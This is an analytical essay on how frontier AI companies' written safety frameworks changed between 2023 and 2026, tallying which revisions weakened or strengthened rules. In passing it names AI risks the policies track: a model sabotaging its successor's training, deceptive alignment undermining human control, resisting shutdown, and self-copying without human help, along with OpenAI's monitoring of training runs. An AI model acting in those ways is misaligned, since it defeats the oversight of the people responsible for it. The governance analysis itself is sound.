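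The most serious problem is that honest revisions can mostly go in one direction. If companies set their first thresholds cautiously because they knew so little, then most of what they learn will justify relaxing them. Suppose an honest revision would weaken a rule 70% of the time. The chance that at least 10 of 12 revisions weaken a rule is then about 25%, so that count would be unremarkable. But if the early frameworks overlooked dangers, or models improved faster than their writers expected, honest revisions could mostly strengthen the rules, and even an equal number of weakening and strengthening revisions would look suspicious. Nobody knows the right percentage and the data can't provide it, so the result depends heavily on what is assumed.

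A count is more informative if the researcher also records how each company explained the change. *Silent Revision* distinguishes changes that a company announced, changes that it left out of its published list, and changes for which it gave no account. For example, the list of twelve changes that OpenAI published with its April 2025 framework didn't mention the new exemption for smaller or adjusted versions of models below High. An omission may only mean that the drafters thought a change was minor, and an announced reason may be a rationalisation, but outsiders can check a stated reason against the evidence. If a company says that a threshold was too strict because its test had stopped being informative, it should be able to produce the results that convinced it.

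### Revisions just before a release

Weakening a rule shortly before releasing a model that would have broken it looks more suspicious than making the same change at another time. To find out whether this happens more often than it would by chance, a researcher has to know how much of the year counts as "shortly before a release". If a company releases four major models a year, the four weeks before each release cover 16 of the year's 52 weeks, or 31%, so a revision on a random date has almost a one in three chance of looking suspicious. One badly timed change is therefore weak evidence, but the chance of three weakening revisions all falling in those weeks at random is about 3%.

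Even then, an honest company might show the same pattern. Staff often discover that a threshold is ambiguous when a model comes close to it, and the people who know the framework best are working with it closely as they prepare for a release. It is fairer to compare revisions that weaken the framework with revisions that strengthen it. If release work exposes flaws, both kinds should become more common before a release. If only weakening revisions do, and especially if they benefit the next model, it is much harder to believe that the company is revising honestly.

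The dates of frameworks and releases are public, so outsiders can attempt this test now, though with very few revisions per company. Publication dates may also mislead, because a company could have drafted a change before the model existed or started drafting it only after its staff saw the model's scores. Outsiders rarely know which, but companies could tell them by publishing the date on which someone first proposed each change.

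### Results just on the permitted side of a limit

Limits can leave traces in the results. Economists use "notch" for a point where a tiny change in behaviour causes a jump in a tax or subsidy. Suppose a car that gets 22.4 miles per gallon owes $1,000 in tax and a car that gets 22.5 owes nothing. A carmaker with a model at 22.4 has a strong reason to find another tenth of a mile per gallon, even though the difference in fuel is trivial. A label that rounds to whole numbers also creates a notch, because it shows 29.5 as 30 but 29.4 as 29.

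If carmakers ignored such limits, about as many cars should fall just below each one as just above it, since nothing about engines or tyres changes at exactly 22.5. Unusually many cars just above the limit and few just below it means that someone was aiming for it. If 100 cars were within a tenth of a mile of the limit, a split near 50–50 would be unremarkable, but 80 above and 20 below would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

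Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found evidence that carmakers adjusted their fuel-economy ratings just enough to qualify for better treatment under both the American Gas Guzzler Tax, which applies to cars with poor fuel economy, and the mandatory fuel-economy labels. The method is attractive because it requires only a large number of ratings and a known limit, without an outside assessor or knowledge of any car's true fuel economy.

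A cluster of results just below a limit is evidence that companies respond to the limit, whether honestly or dishonestly. A carmaker might fit better tyres, which really saves fuel, or choose the most favourable conditions the test allows. An AI company whose model scored slightly over a threshold could train the dangerous knowledge out of it, which is what the threshold is meant to encourage. It could also stop elicitation once it had a passing score, or run several versions of a test and rely on the lowest score. All of these would put the published score just below the threshold. An outsider would have to retest the finished model with more effort to tell them apart. If the dangerous ability were gone, the score would stay low.

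AI companies currently publish too few results for outsiders to tell whether scores cluster near a limit. Many thresholds also have no published number, so outsiders don't know where to look for a cluster. A single result close to a limit, such as one of xAI's, could easily be due to chance. Outsiders could test for clustering if companies set numerical limits before testing and published every score, including those from rounds of testing they later set aside.

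## How have Anthropic's written rules changed?

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. It keeps all nine versions on its website, five with the changes marked. The site still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

### Version 1.0 and its first year

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It also committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It had to devote 1% of compute to elicitation and leave a sixfold margin between a model that passed the tests and one that might be dangerous. By the time it had a model at one safety level, it had to have defined the tests for the next.

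The competitor clause was narrow. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A rival that merely sold a similar model with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without changing the policy. Some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one field, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls had made its models meaningfully less safe.

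Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a three-day delay, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide lenient conduct. But in three of the four cases, its remedy included changing the rule. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified when it could replace a test, and dropped the fixed margin. For the missing elicitation techniques, its only remedy was to do better next time.

### Version 2.0

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic attributed the October 2024 rewrite to what it had learned from a year of using the policy. Some changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a capability threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also began writing Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports, and seeking criticism from staff and outside experts before making decisions.

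Other changes loosened the testing rules. Anthropic said the three-month interval had forced its teams to spend time running tests that they could have spent improving them. It replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. It also replaced the 1% rule with a requirement to match the effort of a likely attacker, which could mean more or less work than before. Giving up numbers is a step backward by the SaferAI researchers' standard, under which companies measure risk and match protections to it.

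Anthropic also stopped relying on pre-set tests and instead required itself to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is stricter in that it puts the burden of proof on the company, but it also lets the company choose the evidence.

Three other changes reduced what the company had to do:

- A model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards under version 1.0. Under version 2.0, this ability prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the old threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought the ability called for ASL-3 at that level.
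- The basic security standard, ASL-2, no longer covered distillation, in which someone trains a model of their own on another model's answers. The company reasoned that models at this level were not yet dangerous enough for it to matter.
- For internal use and trusted customers, access controls and monitoring replaced the requirement to withstand intensive attempts to break the safeguards.

The first two reasons concern danger, so they would make sense even for a company without rivals. The new competitor clause is harder to explain this way. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government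 to act. The clause broadened an earlier exception for a global emergency so that ordinary competition could trigger it. Anthropic's published list of the eleven most notable changes in version 2.0 does not include this one.

### The security change before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.1, of March 2025, tightened the rules by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels. It promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

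In 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had cited the dropped promise as a reason to trust the policy, in reply to a critic who doubted that the company would ever have to pause. He wrote that by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, it would have set the conditions for halting development beyond that level. Anthropic removed the promise about two months before it first activated ASL-3.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic applied ASL-3. It changed a footnote, narrowing the group of people Anthropic had to prevent from stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence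 service. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that few employees would be able to steal the weights, and that the danger from automated AI research lay mostly in sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require theft.

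The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A thief who published the weights, even a single employee, would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The argument also didn't depend on anything new, so Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it reviewed which attackers the standard covered.

The new footnote weakened the standard shortly before Anthropic released Opus 4, which had to meet it. If a skilled engineer with authorised access could have copied the model's weights, Anthropic would have failed the standard under the old footnote but passed under the new one. Outsiders don't know whether such a gap existed. People inside the company had disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled insiders at all, so the revision may partly have settled an ambiguity. A single change just before a release could also be a coincidence. Still, this is the most suspicious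 revision in the policy's history because it altered the standard that the release depended on.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again. Version 2.2 had opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that commitment and separated its own obligations from its recommendations to the industry.

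Stronger security is now one of Anthropic's recommendations rather than a requirement it sets itself. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of model weights on a scale that ends at SL5, and SL4 is meant to stop theft by hostile states. Anthropic's old policy required roughly SL4 for future, more dangerous models. The company now recommends SL4 to the industry but commits itself only to maintaining its ASL-3 protections and researching better ones. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

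Anthropic also changed its list of dangers. It added sabotage by an AI system that the company relies on, such as one that secretly influences how its successor is trained. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons without explaining why. GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think AI is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe involving these weapons.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials took so long that better models were available by the end. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not provide the strongest protections alone. RAND describes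 SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its next safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Ambiguous tests are a reason to change how a company decides, but not a reason to be more lenient. A company that cannot show that a model is safe can treat the model as dangerous, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. The other two reasons concern governments, rivals and cost. Anthropic mainly argued that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe, so by its own account it weakened its rule partly because of competition. The argument may be right, but better knowledge of how dangerous the models are doesn't explain this change.

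### The argument over the pause

Critics and defenders of version 3.0 disagree mainly about whether Anthropic had promised to pause, and less about whether it should have kept such a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not. In 2023, Hubinger had said the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and pointed to a passage in bold type on the policy's second page.

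The defence is that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always included some exception for competitors. GovAI concludes that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression they were binding and failed to correct people who thought so. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the company would never move them.

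The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, finds this too convenient. He argues that Anthropic benefited from the stronger impression because people relied on it when deciding whether to support the company or work there. He also argues that Anthropic, having broken one set of promises, should expect people to discount the next. Habryka takes a similar view, although he calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He thinks a company that is right to break a promise can still owe an explanation of why it made the promise.

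Both critics make a good case about trust. A promise that the company can revise whenever it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little protection, and employees who presented it as more than that misled people, whether or not they meant to. Neither critic argues that Anthropic should have kept the promise anyway, which would be a weaker objection.

GovAI's authors were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise, pause and fall behind; keep the promise but go ahead under the competitor clause, which creates bad incentives; or drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still think the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies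 will weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, well before it had to act on it.

Under its old competitor provisions, Anthropic started with a high standard that it could lower if rivals did less, but it now starts with a lower standard and raises it in certain cases. If it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its serious rivals can already make such an argument, it promises to match them or delay. It will also make a significant effort to adopt any rival's better safeguard if doing so would cost Anthropic no more than it would cost the rival.

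Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic may now be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. Under version 2, the company could relax its safeguards only if a rival had already crossed the threshold or was about to. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can replace a scarce weapons scientist but cannot automate AI research, and no rival has a comparable model. Version 2.2 would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3 or a pause, while version 3.0 requires some further protections but no delay.

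Nine months later, in November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. He still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but thinks companies need to slow down. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company.

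The decision is evidence that a company can act more strictly than its written rules require. Amodei describes the steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them. Version 3.4 does not require them, so Anthropic can end the pause without changing the policy, and the policy would not require it to explain why.

### What Anthropic offered in return

The main additions in version 3.0 were the risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic says it will try not to make them easier just because it is failing to meet them.

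So far Anthropic has met some of its goals early. In February it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, but declared the goal met on 6 October. It then added a plan to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them.

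Through its risk reports, Anthropic has disclosed facts that it could have kept private. In February, it rated the risk from its models as very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it later found that it had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, on which its bioweapon filters were off, and corrected the February rating to low. Outsiders know that the original rating was too favourable only because Anthropic corrected it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote in August that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports. But GovAI has complained that the reports still rely on Anthropic to report on itself, and this remains true because outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

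### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026. In version 3.1, it reworded the AI research threshold and stated that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it to. The statement was neutral because Anthropic already had that freedom. Version 3.2 was stricter because it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer.

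In version 3.3, Anthropic redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The only reason it gave was that the new wording better tracked the threat it was concerned about. The old threshold applied to a model that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to make and use weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. The new one applies to a model that can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon now need only be about as destructive as COVID-19.

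The revised threshold therefore requires a more capable model but includes less destructive weapons. A model that saves an expert team months of laboratory work on an exceptionally deadly weapon but cannot replace the specialist could have crossed the old threshold, but would not cross the new one. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would cross only the new threshold. Anthropic also specified that the comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, a fixed baseline that helps protect against drift. The new wording is more precise, but whether it is stricter depends on which of these abilities models develop first.

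The July revision, version 3.4, mostly concerned the risk reports. Anthropic had previously promised to show the full text to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promises to show it to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The company said it was growing and some information was too sensitive to circulate widely. These reasons are plausible, but the change weakens a check. Anthropic counts on employees who have read the full text to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer employees will now be able to.

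Each report may also describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, which Anthropic said would allow more thorough work. The duty to cover internal models has narrowed too. In version 3.0, Anthropic had to include an internal model that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. By version 3.4, the comparison was with models in earlier risk reports, so Anthropic could leave out a second internal model that was as risky as one it had already reported.

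The rule on redactions, by contrast, became stricter. Anthropic must now note each redaction in the public version of a report, as it had already done in its previous report. It also clarified that outside reviewers may each read a different part of a report, as long as together they cover the whole report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the main changes to the policy since February, including those to the thresholds and redactions.

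### The direction of the changes

Of the changes in the table, 13 weakened a rule and 8 strengthened one, not counting changes to the AI research threshold, which Anthropic reworded several times. A fair coin gives at least 13 heads in 21 tosses 19% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of drift.

The changes that weakened rules differ from those that strengthened them more clearly in kind than in number. Of the 13 that weakened a rule, 11 reduced what Anthropic had to test for, protect against or hold back. Of the 8 that strengthened one, 5 added duties to publish information or accept oversight, and 3 added a danger to the list. Over three years, Anthropic has committed to disclosing more about its decisions while giving itself more freedom in making them. The removal of the pause and the security commitment also matters more than most of the other changes combined.

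| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Threshold added for AI research | Stricter |
| 2.0 | Capability and Safeguards Reports, with internal and outside criticism | Stricter |
| 2.0 | Pre-set tests and the 1% rule replaced with general requirements | Mixed |
| 2.0 | Testing interval extended from three months to six | Weaker |
| 2.0 | Sixfold safety margin replaced with informal estimates | Weaker |
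| 2.0 | Self-copying no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Weaker |
| 2.0 | Distillation removed from the basic security standard | Weaker |
| 2.0 | Lighter requirements for internal and trusted use | Weaker |
| 2.0 | Broader competitor clause | Weaker |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Threshold added for help to state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| 2.1 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Weaker |
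| 2.2 (May 2025) | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Weaker |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Promise to pause dropped | Weaker |
| 3.0 | Security against hostile states became an industry recommendation | Weaker |
| 3.0 | Radiological and nuclear weapons removed | Weaker |
| 3.0 | Sabotage by AI systems added | Stricter |
| 3.0 | Regular risk reports | Stricter |
| 3.0 | Public roadmap of non-binding goals | Stricter |
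| 3.0 | Lower starting standard, with promises to match careful rivals | Mixed |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Freedom to pause stated explicitly | Neutral |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Trust can request outside review and approves reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Mixed |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Fewer employees guaranteed the full risk report | Weaker |
| By 3.4 | Risk reports need not cover the last 30 days or some internal models | Weaker |
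| 3.4 | Existence of every redaction disclosed | Stricter |
| 3.4 | Outside reviewers may divide a report between them | Neutral |

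## How have the rules of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta changed?

If competition makes companies loosen their rules, Anthropic's rivals should have loosened theirs too. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have each replaced their first framework at least once, so readers can compare the versions to see whether the rules loosened.

### OpenAI's first rewrite

In the December 2023 beta version of its rules, OpenAI tracked four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered self-copying and AI research. It rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. OpenAI called the levels speculative and said it expected to keep refining them.

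In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was working on a revision that drew on a year of testing and outside feedback. The new version, dated 15 April, kept two levels, High and Critical, and three tracked dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It also introduced "research categories" for abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet measure for every major release.

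| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked danger | Outside the framework | Weaker |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Tracked danger | Research category | Weaker |
| Surviving and self-copying without help | Critical | Research category | Weaker |
| Automated AI research | Critical if a model can do research alone, such as finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency | Critical if a model is a superhuman research scientist, or progress runs at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Weaker |
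| New biological threats | High if a model enables an expert to create one, even a weak one | Critical if the new threat is highly dangerous; weaker ones no longer count | Weaker |
| Baseline for help to novices | No fixed date | Tools available in 2021 | Stricter |
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Critical if a model can do it across all software projects | Critical if it can do it in many well-defended critical systems | Stricter |
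| Versions trained for a particular misuse | Part of testing | Example of extra testing for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Weaker |
| Retesting | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Weaker |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the tests | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and testers are available | Weaker |
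| Smaller or adjusted versions of models below High | No exemption | Ordinarily no extra measures | Weaker |
| Rivals' models | No competitor clause | Competitor clause | Weaker |
| Models that act against their developers' wishes | One sentence, about Critical models | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability | Stricter |
| Publication | No explicit promise to publish results | Promise to publish results and reasoning for major releases | Stricter |
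| Condition for release | Remaining risk medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mixed |

Ten of these changes weakened a rule and four strengthened one. OpenAI made all of them in a single rewrite, so their content is more informative than their number.

The change to the AI research threshold could matter most. Suppose a model independently finds and confirms a way to train equally good models with half the computing power. In the beta, OpenAI gave almost exactly this example of Critical ability, and it would have had to stop developing the model until safeguards reduced the risk. Under the 2025 text, the discovery alone would not make the model Critical. The 2025 test is based on the pace of progress. OpenAI calls this test a "lagging indicator" and could confirm that a model met it only after the acceleration had lasted for months.

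OpenAI said it removed the low and medium levels because they had played no part in how it ran the process. But medium had been the highest rating allowed for release, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. For biological weapons, a medium rating meant that the model could help experts but gave beginners no meaningful help. OpenAI was supposed to repeat the tests with the model's safeguards in place and confirm that its rating had fallen to medium. Now the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. This could be stricter in some cases, since a model rated medium could still help experts, but outsiders can no longer tell in advance what result would block a release. According to Fortune, the update divided safety experts. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards or copy themselves.

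### Persuasion and fine-tuning

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because its risks did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It said it would handle them through its usage rules and its investigations of misuse, and that many of them needed a response from society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society must respond too, but found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. He pointed to the old Critical level, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI had called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states" in 2023. That sounds like severe harm, so OpenAI's argument works better for the lower levels of persuasion than for the highest.

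The new wording on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, could make the tests less demanding. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for the specific misuse in question. *Scaling AI Safely*, a 2024 assessment by the Federation of American Scientists, cited this promise as one of several costly signals that the company was serious. In the 2025 version, OpenAI still tests a model that almost never refuses, but says the effort should depend on how much access users will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it will release.

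This is reasonable if attackers can reach the model only through OpenAI's own service. But someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model, and OpenAI uses the test results to decide whether to protect the weights to its High standard. If a model scores below High without fine-tuning but would reach High with it, OpenAI may give weaker protection to a model that a thief could make dangerous.

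The Federation of American Scientists found the first frameworks of both OpenAI and Anthropic "insufficiently conservative", which makes it harder to accept a defence OpenAI could offer, that its looser rules correct overcautious first guesses. The Federation also complained that reasonable people would disagree about phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". Its assessment was one organisation's opinion, formed before anyone had much experience with the frameworks.

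The additions on misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, were a real improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, praises OpenAI for addressing the risk from such models inside the company and calls the new structure more sensible. But it calls the proposed safeguards inadequate and notes that OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that they work, which leaves the framework "not much of a commitment" in substance.

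The new competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 text requires a public announcement, among other conditions. But the Safety Advisory Group also takes rivals into account in its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. It considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. A rival's poor protections could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had relaxed anything.

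### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber ability. On 18 August, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework and set out the model's safeguards in *Path to Astra*. Its *Safety* page lists no new version of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release.

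In 2025 OpenAI made it easier for a model to count as Critical in cybersecurity, and sixteen months later it gave Astra that rating. OpenAI described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. That matches the 2025 wording but falls short of the beta's "across all software projects". Astra might still have qualified under the beta, since both texts also cover a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

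OpenAI also introduced stricter requirements before rewriting the framework. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also requires stronger isolation for software that runs code written by models. It says these requirements delayed its research.

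A few months earlier, in May 2026, OpenAI had widened its list of dangers in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, and covers radiological and nuclear weapons together with chemical and biological ones. OpenAI had taken two of these dangers off its main list in 2025. OpenAI (2026) presented the document as an explanation of how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

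### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of three companies' policies, notes that Google's attitude changed between the first two versions. In version 1.0, Google presented itself as a leader that would put protections in place first and hope others followed. In version 2.0, it wrote that whether it put the protections in place itself could depend on whether other developers did something similar.

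In Version 2.0, Google also presented the security levels as recommendations for the whole industry. At one threshold for models that can automate AI research, it recommended protection roughly equal to RAND's SL4 but said it would not adopt this alone. Anthropic similarly separated its own duties from the industry's a year later. Google made its rules stricter by adding deceptive alignment, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, to its list of dangers. It said it might pause development or release if it lacked adequate protections, but did not promise to halt at any threshold.

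Google made the thresholds less precise in version 3.0. For example, it removed the rate, "2x", that version 2.0 had included in the threshold for accelerating AI research. If AI let researchers make progress 2.2 times as fast as before, an outsider who knew this could say that the model had reached the threshold in version 2.0. Under version 3.0, the company has to decide whether the acceleration is large enough, and it could later give a different answer for the same figure. Google may have had a good reason for the change, because there is no agreed way to measure the pace of AI research, but it could have kept the number as a guide and acknowledged that the measurement is rough.

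Version 3.0 also allowed Google to consider how much risk a model would add to that from competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Google could therefore judge a model too risky one year and accept an equally capable one in another, depending on what rivals had released.

In the same version, Google added a harmful manipulation threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also paid more attention to AI systems that might resist shutdown, according to AiNews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains*. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced the version for the company, called it Google's most comprehensive approach yet, which is fair as a description of the dangers it covers. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier. Both companies had access to much the same research,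 so OpenAI's decision can't simply reflect a discovery that the whole field had made.

Version 3.1 was mostly stricter. Besides adding the lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels, Google raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes the update as an improvement overall. Its main criticisms are that the new governance section is thin and that Google still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

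### xAI

When xAI deleted its draft capability thresholds, it also softened its language more broadly. The February 2025 draft described what xAI would do. The August text, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), outlines thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could run none of the procedures and still comply with the framework.

The August text's mention of "quantitative thresholds" is consistent with the finding that xAI had removed its capability thresholds, because a threshold can measure something other than capability. For example, a company might require its model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests. That measures how well the safeguards work, and a very dangerous model could pass if it refused often enough.

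xAI then revised its framework further in response to laws. It wrote the next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, to comply with California's law and adopted that law's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated 30 June, follows the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers. In it, xAI says that it continuously evaluates whether emerging dangers are serious enough to require new controls.

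A law can make a company cover more dangers, but it can also reward vague wording. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, and a company that says only that it "may" run a test doesn't violate its framework by skipping the test.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. The index also covers areas such as research and governance, so the drop doesn't show that xAI's framework became weaker.

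### Meta

In its first framework, from early 2025, Meta classified a model's danger partly by comparing it with other tools. To reach the most serious level, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a terrorist group could carry out the same attack with a rival's model, Meta's model could fall below that level however dangerous it was. Unlike most competitor clauses, this test lets rivals' models affect the label itself. It also creates a problem when two companies release equally dangerous models at about the same time, because each can cite the other's model as evidence that its own is not unique.

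OpenAI drew on Meta's framework for its own criteria in April 2025, but it compares harms with a world without advanced AI. It tracks a danger only if the harm would be "net new" compared with that world, so rivals' models can't change the result.

On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it published together with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "more rigorous" and said that it covered a broader range of risks. The framework now includes loss of control, as well as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. That summer, the Future of Life Institute raised Meta from sixth place to fourth. Meta made these changes while it was trying to catch up with the leading companies, which suggests that competition doesn't always weaken safety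 rules.

### Twelve frameworks compared

Stelling and colleagues scored the rules of twelve companies, but before the 2026 versions came out. They gave 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, and explained each with quotations and suggestions for improvement so that others can check them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

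| Part of risk management | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The gaps help to distinguish what companies don't know how to do from what they are reluctant to do. Even the best practices on analysing risk reach only 28%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this well. A lack of scientific knowledge can't explain the gaps in governance, because other industries have long used internal audits and senior risk officers, and some AI companies have adopted similar measures. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a position similar to an executive risk officer.

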